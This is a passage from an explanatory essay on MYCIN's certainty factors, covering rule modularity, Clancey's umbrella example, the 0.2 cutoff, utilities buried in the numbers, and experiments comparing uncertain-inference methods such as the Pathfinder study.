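The method relied on the people writing the rules to handle dependent evidence. In his thesis, Shortliffe insisted that they put dependent pieces of evidence in a single rule, and called for a check on whether each new rule interacted badly with the existing ones. This was good advice, but it worked only if somebody noticed the dependence. A developer who stacks several safety filters today likewise has to find out whether they miss the same attacks.

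### Two kinds of modularity

Dependence was easy to miss because the rules looked self-contained. In *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, a paper first written in the 1980s, Heckerman and Horvitz (2013) argue that people who praised rules as modular were confusing two properties. Syntactic modularity means that a programmer can add or delete a rule without rewriting the others, and the program will still run. Semantic modularity means that the other rules also remain true after such a change. MYCIN's builders designed its rules to be syntactically modular and tended to assume that they were semantically modular too.

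The computer scientist Judea Pearl divided modularity into two principles. Under the first, which Heckerman calls the principle of detachment, anyone who knows that a rule's premise is true can draw its conclusion, however they learned the premise. Under the principle of locality, they can draw it whatever else they know. Rules without exceptions satisfy both. For example, if two lines are parallel, they do not intersect, regardless of how someone found out that they are parallel or what else that person knows. A rule with a certainty factor (CF) must also satisfy both principles if its number is to stay fixed.

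An uncertain rule rarely meets the conditions for being combined one at a time, because its certainty factor summarises exceptions that the rule leaves out. A burglary might fail to set off an alarm because the battery is flat or the burglar has cut a wire. The certainty factor covers both possibilities, so any information about the battery should change it.

Heckerman and Horvitz give a simple example in which semantic modularity fails because the same observation needs two different CFs. Someone draws balls from one of two urns without putting them back. The first urn contains one white ball and two black ones, and the second contains two white and one black. If the first ball drawn is white, a black second ball has a CF of 0.5 for the conclusion that the balls come from the first urn. If the first ball is black, a black second ball proves that conclusion, because only the first urn has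 two black balls, so the CF is 1.

If each ball is put back before the next draw, the draws are conditionally independent, and one number per rule is enough with two urns. With a third urn it is no longer enough, as Johnson's theorem implies. Suppose the first urn holds one white ball and one black, the second only white balls and the third only black ones. A black ball on the first draw leaves the probability of the first urn unchanged, so the rule's CF is 0. But if a white ball has already ruled out the third urn, a black ball proves that the urn is the first, and the same rule's CF is 1.

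### An earthquake and a radio report

The burglar-alarm story originally suited certainty factors fairly well. Watson's call and Mrs. Gibbons's call are not independent given a burglary, because a call from Watson suggests that the alarm worked, which makes a call from Mrs. Gibbons more likely. The rules account for this by treating both calls as evidence of the alarm, and the alarm as evidence of a burglary. Heckerman considers this better than a simple Bayesian program, which would connect the calls directly to the burglary.

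Then Holmes remembers reading in the manual that an earthquake can set off the alarm, and turns on the radio. Heckerman adds two rules, one from a newscast to an earthquake, with a CF of 0.9998, and one from an earthquake to the alarm, with a CF of 0.95. If the radio reports an earthquake, Holmes should be surer than before that the alarm sounded. He should also be less worried about a burglar, because the earthquake explains the alarm. The formulas give:

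alarm, from the earthquake: 0.95 × 0.9998 = 0.95

alarm, from the earthquake and both calls: 0.95 + 0.95 − (0.95 × 0.95) = 0.9975

burglary: 0.99 × 0.9975 = 0.988

Before the newscast reported an earthquake, the CF for a burglary was 0.94. The corresponding likelihood ratio was 17 before the newscast and 80 after it, so the report multiplied the odds of a burglary by almost five. If nobody had telephoned, the newscast alone would have given the burglary a CF of 0.94.

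This is a failure of detachment. The rule from the alarm to the burglary works when Holmes learns about the alarm from its effects, such as a neighbour's call. It fails when he infers the alarm from a different cause, such as an earthquake. Pearl calls reasoning from effects to causes diagnostic, and reasoning from causes to effects predictive. A program can pass an increase in belief from one diagnostic step to another, but it should not pass a predictive increase through a diagnostic rule. MYCIN's serial formula treats both cases the same way. It assumes that the earthquake and the burglary are independent once Holmes knows whether the alarm sounded, but if it did sound, each is evidence against the other.

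One repair is to add a rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary, with a CF of −0.7. Heckerman points out that this creates a failure of locality. If Holmes has received no calls, news of an earthquake should not change his belief about a burglary, but the new rule applies whether or not anyone has called.

A programmer could set the new number to −0.94, which on these figures would cancel the support for burglary that comes through the alarm. The newscast would then have no effect on burglary without the calls, and with them it would lower the certainty factor for burglary from 0.94 to about 0.79. But −0.94 is just the product of two other rules' numbers, 0.99 and 0.95, with the sign reversed. It doesn't describe any fact about earthquakes and burglars. Anyone who edited either rule would have to recalculate it, so the program would still be syntactically modular but would lose the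 convenience that made modularity useful.

Similar cases are common in medicine. Henrion quotes a diagnostic rule from the work of William Clancey, a member of the MYCIN group: if the patient has a petechial rash (tiny spots of bleeding under the skin) and does not have leukemia, then neisseria, a kind of bacterium, may be present. The rule excludes leukemia because leukemia could also explain the rash. A program that also diagnosed leukemia would need the reverse rule: if the patient has the rash and does not have neisseria, then leukemia may be present. Each rule would then depend on the other's conclusion, and the result could depend on which evidence arrived first.

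Heckerman and Horvitz generalise the point. When one finding has two possible causes, and separate evidence bears on either cause, no fixed certainty factors on the rules from the finding to its causes can be right. They found it hard to imagine a field where this never happened and every question had only two answers.

### Clancey's umbrella

Clancey had encountered the problem in March 1976, during the argument over Victor Yu's meningitis rules. In a memo to the group, he described three rules for deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A forecast with a 20% chance of rain supports rain at 0.1, many clouds also support it at 0.1, and summer counts against it at −0.9. Each number seemed reasonable to him until he combined them.

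| What is known | CF from the formula | Clancey's own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast and clouds | 0.19 | No figure, but the formula is acceptable |
| Forecast and summer | −0.8 | 0.21 |
| Clouds and summer | −0.8 | No figure, but the formula is wrong |
| Forecast, clouds and summer | −0.71 | 0.5 |

(The memo's −0.19 in the first row must be a slip, since two CFs of 0.1 combine to 0.19.) With all three findings, the formula counts strongly against rain, but Clancey expected rain. Van Melle's later formula for mixed signs would have done worse, giving −0.89 for clouds in summer.

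Clouds are stronger evidence of rain in summer than in winter. Clancey explained that he expected neither clouds nor a forecast of rain in summer, while both were common in winter. Suppose that every rainy day is cloudy, that half of dry winter days are cloudy, and that only one dry summer day in fifty is. The likelihood ratio of clouds is then 2 in winter and 50 in summer, which gives CFs of 0.5 and 0.98 respectively. Clouds and summer are not independent on dry days, so no single CF is correct for the rule about clouds. This problem is different from counting the same fact twice, and it would be harder to catch by looking for duplicated evidence.

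Clancey had given a medical version in an e-mail a few days earlier. Several weak findings might each suggest a fungal infection, but a doctor who saw them together might wonder why anyone had prescribed corticosteroids to a patient with that condition. The combination would need an explanation, but the formula would only produce a larger total.

According to the memo, this means that for every set of rules with the same conclusion that can succeed together, the formula has to give the same CF an expert would give after considering all their conditions at once. Ten such rules can form 1,013 combinations of two or more, and the expert would have to approve the combined CF for each. Clancey admitted that the underlying independence condition was already in Shortliffe's writings, and that he had read them several times without appreciating it. He had assumed that "because a rule looks like a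 discrete object it is necessarily modular."

Yu maintained that the conditions in his meningitis rules were independent, and that keeping them separate let the program cover subtle situations it would otherwise have missed. Clancey agreed that there was no problem if the conditions were independent. He came to think that very weak rules might be more likely to be independent, since a finding that became important in combination with others would probably have been given a higher certainty factor. Heckerman and Horvitz report that Buchanan and Shortliffe conceded, in the closing remarks of their 1984 book, that many of MYCIN's rules were not semantically modular.

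### Why one rule and three rules disagreed

The same assumptions explain why splitting "if A or B or C, then D" into three rules raised the CF from 0.5 to 0.875 in the earlier example. The two forms are equivalent for rules without exceptions, because once A has proved D, B and C add nothing.

When rules are uncertain, writing the conditions as one rule or as separate rules implies different assumptions about how they are related. The single rule uses the highest CF among its conditions, so a second or third true condition adds no support, as if they were all signs of the same thing. Parallel combination treats them as separate findings that each deserve full weight. The first approach may be closer to the truth for chills, sweating and a high temperature, and the second for three unrelated laboratory results. The choice should depend on how the conditions are medically related, but in MYCIN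 it could depend on how someone had written the rule.

Henrion makes a similar point about "and". The lower of two probabilities is the probability of both conditions only if the conditions overlap as much as possible, so that the less probable one implies the other. If two conditions have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the probability of both can be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. It is 0.3 if they are independent, but the minimum rule always gives 0.5. MYCIN therefore assumed that conditions within a rule overlapped as much as possible, while it treated findings in different rules as conditionally independent.

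Adams found the same weakness when the program combined two hypotheses instead of two findings. If the hypotheses cannot both be true, the minimum rule can still give a positive measure of belief to the claim that both are. The claim that one of them is true should be more probable than either hypothesis alone, but the maximum rule gives it no more support than the stronger hypothesis.

Carli Scott, another member of the group, found a way to keep an "or" together by writing it as a single condition inside an "and" rule, so an author could choose whether to split it. An author could also adjust the numbers until both versions agreed, but the builders didn't expect anyone to do so. The author would have had to work out in advance which conditions were likely to occur together, and the number on each rule would then have depended on the others.

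### A rule for every combination

There was one complete remedy within the rule format. If findings interact, the author can write a separate rule for each combination of them, with its own CF. Clancey proposed this for the umbrella, adding a rule for the forecast in summer and another for the forecast, clouds and summer together. Heckerman and Horvitz, in *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty*, did the same for a version of the Holmes story with one telephone call:

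| Telephone call | Earthquake on the radio | CF for a burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.1 |
| Yes | No | 0.8 |
| No | Yes | −0.01 |
| No | No | −0.05 |

These rules handle the story correctly. The call is strong evidence of a burglary by itself, but weak evidence once the radio newscast has explained the alarm. Without a call, the newscast hardly changes the belief in a burglary. Only one of the four rules can apply at a time, so the program never has to combine them and avoids the faults in parallel combination.

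But the rules no longer explain the numbers, because they leave out the alarm and the fact that an earthquake can set it off. An expert reading the third rule would have trouble explaining why its CF is −0.01. Heckerman also objects that the format ties together things that are only remotely connected, such as a neighbour's sense of humour and a radio bulletin.

The rules are also difficult to change. After the newscast, Holmes realises that it is the first of April and remembers the trick he played on his neighbour a year ago. The date affects only how far he should trust the telephone call. But in this format, every rule needs one version for the first of April and another for every other day, which doubles the number of rules. If the radio signal is poor and Holmes has to infer the earthquake from many small clues, each clue doubles the number of rules again.

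Some combinations can share a rule, and findings that do not interact can stay separate. Someone writing rules who knew exactly which findings interacted could write fewer of them, but the format had no place to record which findings those were. In the worst case, n yes-or-no findings need 2ⁿ rules for one conclusion, the same growth that had made a full table of probabilities impractical. Nine findings that all interacted would have required 512 rules, more than MYCIN had in total in 1978.

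## The 0.2 cutoff and the costs hidden in the numbers

The combination formulas produce a total, but they don't determine how high it must be before a program acts on it. MYCIN used a threshold (or cutoff), the score at which a system switches from one action to another. It treated any condition with a certainty factor of 0.2 or less as unknown.

According to Shortliffe, MYCIN counted an organism's identity as known if the best-supported candidate had a CF above 0.2. For yes-or-no questions, it treated anything from −0.2 to 0.2 as unknown, because a CF of −0.9 for "yes" is the same as 0.9 for "no". It checked a rule's conditions in order and rejected the rule at the first one that failed. In practice, the serial formula therefore returned zero for weakly supported evidence as well as for evidence with a negative CF.

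The builders added the cutoff to save computation and questions. A rule's least certain condition limits how much the rule can contribute. If the first condition has a certainty of 0.15 and the rule has a certainty factor of 0.8, the rule can add at most 0.12, whatever the doctor says about the other conditions. Checking those conditions could take several more rules and questions. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of the 1984 book, adds that a sick patient shows a little evidence of almost every disease, so the cutoff also kept MYCIN from treating for all of them. That chapter calls the value arbitrary, and Shortliffe says the group chose it empirically. The formal theory of 1975 does not include the cutoff.

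The contributions that MYCIN skipped could have added up. Five rules that each lost 0.12 in this way would have combined to 0.47.

Jerry Wallis, who later used CFs to model chains of causes, applied the cutoff to whole lines of reasoning. If three rules worth 0.4, 0.7 and 0.7 lead from a finding to a goal, even a finding known with certainty gives the goal only 0.196, which is below the cutoff, so the program need not ask about that finding. The same finding might still matter for another goal, since it would contribute 0.36 through rules worth 0.4 and 0.9. Wallis therefore proposed recording how thoroughly the program had investigated each question, so that it would not later treat an abandoned question as one with no answer.

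### Two weak rules and three

Two rules with CFs of 0.1 combine to 0.19. MYCIN treated that conclusion as unknown because it was below the 0.2 cutoff, and any rule that depended on it contributed nothing. A third rule at 0.1 brings the total to 0.271. A later rule with a CF of 0.8 can contribute 0.8 × 0.271 = 0.217, which is enough to trigger another rule.

A third rule hardly changes the evidence. Under Heckerman's interpretation, two such rules multiply the odds by 1.23 and three multiply them by 1.37, so a prior probability of 20% rises to 24% with two rules and 26% with three.

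Any yes-or-no decision has a jump like this somewhere, because a doctor either gives the drug or doesn't. But MYCIN also applied its cutoff to intermediate conclusions, before anyone had to decide anything. It could have passed the 0.19 along and left the decision until the end.

*Major Lessons from This Work* says rule authors sometimes set CFs with the cutoff in mind. It gives the example of two rules for streptococcus with CFs of 0.1 each, which together were not enough to put the organism on the list. An author who chose 0.1 for that reason was deciding how many other rules had to agree before MYCIN would consider streptococcus.

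When the builders counted the CFs in their rules, they found peaks at 0.8 and 0.2. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* attributes the lower peak to 0.2 being the smallest value that would get a conclusion past the threshold. But by Shortliffe's definition, 0.2 falls just short, so a rule with that CF needed a little support from another rule. The builders might also have chosen 0.2 partly because it is a round number.

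### How one opposing rule could win

The cutoff made the original formula for mixed evidence much more dangerous. In the earlier example, one opposing rule of 0.8 cut a hypothesis from 0.999 to 0.199. That was already a poor summary of the evidence, and because it was below 0.2, MYCIN treated it as no belief at all and dropped the hypothesis.

More supporting rules could not have saved the hypothesis, because uncertain rules never bring the total in favour to 1, and subtracting 0.8 therefore always leaves less than the 0.2 cutoff. A single opposing rule at 0.8 was in effect a veto. At 0.7, the same rule would have left 0.299, enough for the hypothesis to survive. An expert choosing between 0.7 and 0.8 is unlikely to have had this in mind.

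Van Melle's revised formula gives about 0.99 instead. As likelihood ratios, the supporting rules multiply the odds by 1,000 and the opposing rule divides them by 5, for a net factor of 200. To bring the total down to 0.2, the opposing rule would now need a CF of about −0.9988. The revision also let MYCIN store one running total for each hypothesis instead of two, but the builders kept the cutoff at 0.2.

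### The argument over Yu's meningitis rules

The cutoff caused much of the group's disagreement in February and March 1976 about Victor Yu's meningitis rules. Many of these rules covered clinical signs that were weak individually, and Yu had chosen his scale, in steps of 0.05, so that the right collection of signs would pass 0.2. With the parallel formula, passing 0.2 takes five rules at 0.05, three at 0.1 or two at 0.15.

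Carli Scott, who summarised the group's meeting, saw nothing new in this, since earlier rules had used 0.25, 0.3 and 0.35, which are just as close together. Clancey replied that he was worried about the range in which Yu was being precise. He had found that changing a rule's CF by as much as 0.2 made no difference to which rules succeeded, as long as the CF stayed above 0.2. Below 0.2, a small change could decide whether later rules ran at all. If an author adjusted numbers in that range to improve the program's performance, the rule would no longer be an independent piece of medical knowledge.

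Clancey also could not see how something could be evidence and still count as unknown. He wrote that "evidence gathered by a rule should be an all-or-nothing thing". He would have preferred MYCIN to record each sign as definitely noticed and then combine the signs with laboratory findings in explicit rules. He suspected that Yu's small rules were pieces of larger ones, and he developed this worry a few days later in his umbrella example.

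Buchanan shared the objection that the numbers looked too precise. Yu's system seemed fragile to Jan Aikins, who asked whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without damaging it. Yu answered that adding rules to MYCIN had always been easy but justifying them had not, and that the difficulty showed when the program began to recommend the wrong treatment. He thought the doctor would do better with the rules in Yu's system than with the older bacteremia rules, because the newer ones came with reference points and guidelines.

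Yu welcomed the disagreement from experts elsewhere that Aikins feared. He wrote that the group was dealing with human lives, and that if a doctor on the East Coast had data contradicting one of their numbers, the group had better know about it. He answered her complaint that this took time away from adding medical knowledge by citing the passage in Matthew about the house built on sand.

Yu was right that a number with a stated criterion is easier to criticise, because others can check whether it meets the criterion. But his replies also supported Clancey's concern. He said he had picked 0.2 only because MYCIN already used it to judge whether an organism was significant, and that he could easily adjust his CFs to another cutoff. If changing the cutoff meant changing the CFs, the CFs could not have been measuring only the strength of the medical evidence.

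### Pseudomonas and the price of a mistake

Scott's summary also recorded Shortliffe's suggestion that the meningitis rules separate the identity of an organism from the decision to treat for it. He thought a cutoff made sense for the treatment decision because it was yes or no. Doctors did something similar when they collected small clinical signs and decided whether there were enough to treat for an organism. Buchanan wanted the change made as soon as possible.

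This would have separated the two questions, but the rules' numbers still mixed them. A utility is a number for how good or bad an outcome is, regardless of how probable it is. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* concedes that most of MYCIN's CFs combined probability with costs and benefits, and reports the criticism that utilities were "buried" in them. One rule suggested treating burned patients for pseudomonas, although several other organisms also infect burns. Pseudomonas is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics, so the rule gave it extra weight to make sure MYCIN considered it.

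MYCIN's rule writers had a practical reason to raise the certainty factors (CFs) of dangerous organisms, since doing so could help keep them on the list of organisms to treat. MYCIN ranked the organisms by CF and cut the list at the largest gap, without considering how deadly each one was.

Rule 40 shows how hard it became to say what a CF meant. If the organism came from the blood and was already suspected to be pseudomonas, and the patient had a particular kind of skin lesion, the rule added 0.8 support for pseudomonas. Shortliffe originally described this as evidence, since an expert who already suspected pseudomonas would believe it more strongly after seeing the lesions. *Major Lessons from This Work* says rules of this form increase the importance of a conclusion, and proposes reading CFs in general as measures of how important it is to act. The builders said they had combined belief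 and utility in one number because infectious disease experts were unwilling or unable to give separate figures. They also called their attempt to justify CFs theoretically "flawed".

### Setting a cutoff from costs

Decision theory keeps probabilities and costs apart until the moment of choice. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states the general rule for a program that sorts cases into classes: choose the class with the lowest expected cost. For a doctor deciding whether to treat an infection, a false alarm means treating a patient who doesn't have it, and a miss means failing to treat one who does. If p is the probability of the infection and correct decisions cost nothing:

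expected cost of treating = (1 − p) × C(false alarm)

expected cost of not treating = p × C(miss)

Treating is better when the first figure is smaller, which happens when:

p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. If the two are equally bad, it is 0.5, and if a miss is 99 times as bad, it is 0.01. Pseudomonas should therefore have a lower cutoff than a milder organism, even when the evidence for both is equally strong. The documentation of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, still warns users that the default of 0.5 is probably not the best cutoff when some mistakes are worse than others.

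Doctors can often also order a test before deciding whether to treat. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives one threshold for testing and a higher one for treating without a test. Both depend on the benefits and risks of the treatment and on the reliability and risks of the test. MYCIN used the same 0.2 cutoff to decide whether to keep asking questions and whether a conclusion counted, although an extra question does much less harm than a wrong drug.

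The formula also shows what went wrong when authors put costs into the rules. In odds, the condition for treating becomes:

prior odds × likelihood ratio × (C(miss) / C(false alarm)) > 1

The cost ratio multiplies the odds just as evidence does, so raising an organism's score because it is dangerous can make sense. But the ratio should enter the calculation only once. Suppose the evidence justifies a CF of 0.3 for each of three independent signs of pseudomonas, and a rule writer raises each to 0.5 because the organism is deadly. This multiplies the odds by an extra 1.4 for a patient with one sign, but by 1.4³, or about 2.7, for a patient with all three, although the organism is no deadlier in that patient. If a new drug then made pseudomonas easy to treat, someone would have to find every inflated rule and work out how much of its number had been a cost.

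### Why 0.2 could not be a probability cutoff

A CF, as Horvitz and Heckerman stress, measures only a change in belief, while the decision-theoretic formula needs a posterior probability. MYCIN's cutoff therefore doesn't show that its builders thought a miss was four times as bad as a false alarm. The table compares the original definition of a CF with Heckerman's likelihood-ratio version. The last column uses Heckerman's version to show the CF at which treatment would become worthwhile, given that four-to-one ratio.

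| Prior | Posterior at a CF of 0.2, 1975 definition | Posterior at a CF of 0.2, likelihood-ratio version | CF needed for a posterior of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21% | 1.2% | 0.96 |
| 10% | 28% | 12% | 0.56 |
| 20% | 36% | 24% | 0 |
| 50% | 60% | 56% | −0.75 |

The first row is the best case for MYCIN. For a rare organism and a single rule, a cutoff of 0.2 on the 1975 CF could approximate a cutoff on probability. On the likelihood-ratio version, no single CF cutoff works for both rare and common infections. A doctor with these costs should wait for a CF of 0.96 before treating an infection with a prior of 1%, but should treat one with a prior of 50% even after fairly strong evidence against it.

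A program would need the priors to convert its CFs into probabilities, and the costs to choose a cutoff for each decision. MYCIN's rules recorded neither separately. In *Using Decision Theory to Justify Heuristics*, Langlotz, Shortliffe and Fagan (1986) later took a rule from MYCIN and used decision theory to calculate when following it was worthwhile.

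## What the experiments showed about getting the numbers right

Despite these faults, MYCIN gave good advice. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared its prescriptions for meningitis with those of infectious-disease specialists. The judges did not know that one of the prescribers was a program.

A doctor unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records, including at least one each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis. MYCIN, five members of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from a written summary of each case. The treatment the patient had actually received counted as a tenth prescription. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated every prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative,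 or unacceptable.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings | Cases in which most judges accepted the treatment | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Best-rated faculty member | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Average of the five faculty members | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

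MYCIN beat the best faculty member by two ratings out of 80. This is good evidence that it was about as good as the specialists, but not that it was better. Doctors can also do well in the last column by prescribing too much. The county hospital's doctors missed nothing, but they gave two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

The trial tested the whole program, and nobody ran MYCIN with another method of handling uncertainty to see whether the certainty factors (CFs) helped. Yu and colleagues credited the result mostly to MYCIN's knowledge, which was more detailed than most doctors' and more up to date than any textbook, and to the fact that a program never overlooks a rare disease.

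### Rounding the certainty factors

*Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reports a 1979 test of the CFs themselves, in which William Clancey and Greg Cooper reran the same ten cases after rounding every rule's CF to a coarser scale. With five intervals, a rule's CF could only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. With two, it could only be 0, 0.5 or 1. They rounded negative CFs the same way and did not change the combination formulas.

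| Intervals in the scale | Cases with the same list of organisms | Cases with the same treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 5 | 7 | 10 |
| 4 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 |

In the last row, MYCIN's two most common uncertain CFs, 0.8 and 0.2, become 1 and 0, so strong evidence counts as proof and weak evidence has no effect. Seven of the ten patients would still have received the same drugs.

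The test also bears on Yu's 1976 claim that MYCIN was sensitive to the CFs on his meningitis rules. A scale of ten intervals can't represent the steps of 0.05 he used, yet using it changed one list of organisms and no treatments.

Clancey had expected something like this from the way MYCIN used its rules. Its chains of reasoning were short and a rule's conditions were often known with certainty, so multiplying certainty factors in serial combination had little effect. A single rule often settled a question, so parallel combination mattered only for a few key questions. Treatment recommendations changed even less because one drug works against many organisms.

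The same facts explain why the faults in the formulas did so little harm, since MYCIN did not depend on them very much. Heckerman pointed out that MYCIN broke several of the conditions his repaired version needed and still performed as well as experts. He suggested that a detailed treatment of uncertainty was perhaps not critical to it. A program with long chains and many overlapping rules would have less protection from faulty formulas.

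Rounding is also a fairly mild error, because it changes all rules with the same CF by the same amount and never ranks a weaker rule above a stronger one. An expert who badly misjudged a few important rules might do more damage than Clancey and Cooper did by rounding all of them.

### What tuning could not repair

If exact values matter so little, a builder might hope to remove the remaining errors by adjusting the numbers until the program gives the right answers. *The Role of Tuning Uncertain Inference Systems* (Wise, Perrin and colleagues, 2013), first written in the 1980s, measured how well this works.

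The experiments used 109 small, randomly generated problems, each with two findings and one conclusion, and probability theory to calculate the right answers. Each finding could be nearly certain, nearly ruled out or somewhere in between, which gave 25 combinations per problem. For every problem, a search procedure set each method's numbers to the values that brought its answers closest to the right ones. No human expert could tune a system that well, so the results are an upper limit on each method's accuracy.

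| Method | Numbers to set | Average error | Error on the worst problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 5 | 0.048 | 0.156 |
| PROSPECTOR | 7 | 0.047 | 0.148 |
| Linear equation | 3 | 0.048 | 0.152 |
| Independence model | 4 | 0.006 | 0.036 |

An average error of about five percentage points would be tolerable for many purposes. But MYCIN did no better than the linear equation, which only multiplies the probability of each finding by a weight and adds the results. The researchers had included the equation as a baseline and expected it to do worst. The two methods also went wrong on almost exactly the same problems (their errors had a correlation of 0.96).

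The linear equation is only right if the effects of the findings add up:

probability with both findings = probability with the first alone + probability with the second alone − probability with neither

Suppose a machine is malfunctioning 10% of the time when its temperature and pressure are both normal, and 20% of the time when only one is high. The equation gives a 20 + 20 − 10 = 30% chance of a malfunction when both are high. If the true figure is 90%, because the two high readings are much stronger evidence together than separately, no weights can fit all four figures. The tuned MYCIN's error grew in proportion to the gap between the true figure and the equation's. The line that Wise and colleagues fitted to their results predicts an error of about 0.07 for this machine.

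The independence model has a separate number for each of the four combinations, so it can store the 90% directly. It is in effect the linear equation with an interaction term, a number for what the two findings mean together. It is named for its assumption that findings are independent across all cases, the assumption in MYCIN's formulas that Adams found hardest to believe. It still won easily, because the interaction term mattered more than a realistic assumption about independence. It has the familiar drawback of needing a number for every combination.

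*Satisfaction of Assumptions is a Weak Predictor of Performance* (Wise, 2013) tested PROSPECTOR on problems generated so that its independence assumptions were exactly true. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than the linear equation, PROSPECTOR scored 0.52 and the independence model 0.90. PROSPECTOR's formula is exact when the findings are certain, but it interpolates when they are uncertain, and that approximation lowered its score more than a false assumption lowered the independence model's. Wise gave no score for MYCIN's formulas on these problems and saw no reason to expect them to do much better.

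Both studies used only two findings, and neither let MYCIN or PROSPECTOR use "and" rules, which might have captured a case like the machine. The problems were also random, so they don't show how often real findings interact this strongly.

In *Experimentally Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability*, Wise (2013) tested MYCIN's formulas, without tuning, on sets of one to twelve rules. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is random guessing, MYCIN's average scores ranged from 0.517 to 0.998. Wise then corrected the serial formula so that disbelief in a rule's evidence lowered belief in its conclusion instead of having no effect, but this correction could make the results worse.

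On the rules where MYCIN had done worst, the correction raised the score to 0.997. But the corrected version's own worst score was 0.011, barely better than guessing, and the four sets of rules where it scored lowest were all among those where MYCIN had scored highest. The correction had removed a fault that was cancelling out another one, the minimum rule for "and". When one condition looked true and another false, the corrected program reacted strongly to the false one and ignored the true one. The original program left the probability at the prior, which was often nearer the truth.

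### Sixty people and an imaginary machine

People, rather than search procedures, build expert systems, and many developers defended their methods by saying that people found them natural to use. Vaughan, Perrin and colleagues (2013) tested that claim in *Comparing Expert Systems Built Using Different Uncertain Inference Systems*, using the machine described above, which they invented.

Sixty volunteers from the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas learned by trial and error to judge from the two readings whether the machine was malfunctioning. They practiced until they were right about 85% of the time; the best possible score was 87%. Each person then built a small expert system using one of six methods, assigned at random, and adjusted it until satisfied. Finally, each system diagnosed thirty new cases.

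One of the methods was EMYCIN, a general version of MYCIN without the medical rules. Two others came from fuzzy set theory, in which a reading can be "high" to a degree, and Dempster-Shafer theory, in which some belief can stay uncommitted between the hypotheses.

| Method | Correct when the readings agreed | Correct when only one reading was high |
|---|---|---|
| EMYCIN | 90% | 31% |
| PROSPECTOR | 85% | 26% |
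| Independence model | 87% | 74% |
| Linear equation | 85% | 53% |
| Fuzzy sets | 84% | 57% |
| Dempster-Shafer | 93% | 60% |

When only one reading was high, the machine was working 80% of the time. A system that always answered "working" in these cases would have beaten all six methods, and the EMYCIN systems did worse than a coin toss. Yet the people who built the EMYCIN systems knew the right answer, and during training they had been no more likely than anyone else to guess "malfunction" in such cases.

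Vaughan and colleagues traced the problem to inflated numbers. Converted to a common scale from 0 to 1, the EMYCIN builders' figures for the two kinds of mixed case averaged 0.81 and 0.59, compared with 0.43 and 0.40 for the independence model. The researchers think people could not tune their rules for cases with one high reading and cases with two at the same time. This makes sense, because raising the number on a single high reading improves the answer when both readings are high but worsens it when only one is. EMYCIN allowed "and" rules, and at least one person built a very accurate system with each method. But the EMYCIN and PROSPECTOR systems with explicit rules for mixed cases generally did worse than those without.

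Only ten people tested each method, and a few dozen practice trials give far less experience than years in a profession. The independence model also had a built-in advantage, because people using it were asked directly how often the machine malfunctioned with one high reading. EMYCIN's builders had to work out for themselves which numbers would produce the answer they already knew. This difference seems more a reason to prefer the independence model than a flaw in the comparison.

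### Pathfinder's lymph nodes

The best comparison in a real field came from Pathfinder, a program that helped pathologists identify 51 lymph-node diseases from biopsies. In *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, first presented in 1988, Heckerman (2013) recalls that his group switched the program to Bayes' theorem without telling the expert who was testing it. After a few cases the expert said, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!" Other researchers argued at the time that the choice of method hardly mattered in large systems, so Heckerman ran a formal test.

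He compared three methods, all using the same probabilities from the same expert:

- Simple Bayes is the "idiot Bayes" of MYCIN's day.
- The odds-likelihood method multiplies likelihood ratios, which is equivalent to parallel combination with Heckerman's repaired CFs. With 51 rival diseases it runs into Johnson's theorem: the resulting probabilities did not add up to 1, so the program rescaled them.
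- The naive Dempster-Shafer method takes the posterior probability of a disease given each finding alone, and merges these figures with the formula x + y − xy.

Despite its name, the naive Dempster-Shafer method is MYCIN's parallel combination with posterior probabilities entered as certainty factors. Horvitz and Heckerman had accused MYCIN's builders of confusing the two.

A pathology resident recorded the findings for 26 biopsies, each with a different diagnosis. Heckerman dropped two cases because the expert found the lists of findings confusing and two of the methods had given every disease a probability of zero. For the other 24, the expert gave his own probabilities and rated each method's answers from 0 to 10 without knowing which method had produced them. He also estimated how bad every possible misdiagnosis would be, in micromorts (one micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death).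 The reference diagnosis was the one with the least expected harm according to the expert's probabilities.

| Method | Matched the reference diagnosis | Expert's rating | Average harm from diagnostic error, in micromorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 17 of 24 | 8.52 | 831 |
| Odds-likelihood | 17 of 24 | 7.33 | 831 |
| Naive Dempster-Shafer | 12 of 24 | 0.03 | 10,587 |

Using the naive method instead of simple Bayes was therefore like accepting an extra 1-in-100 chance of death. The method counted the prior again with every finding. It also had no way to count a finding against a disease, so even a finding that ruled a disease out left its score unchanged. Heckerman suspected that this second fault hurt performance more. MYCIN avoided that fault because it had negative CFs, so the 0.03 does not measure MYCIN's performance. It does show how badly a sensible-looking formula can perform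 when its inputs are accurate but measure the wrong quantity.

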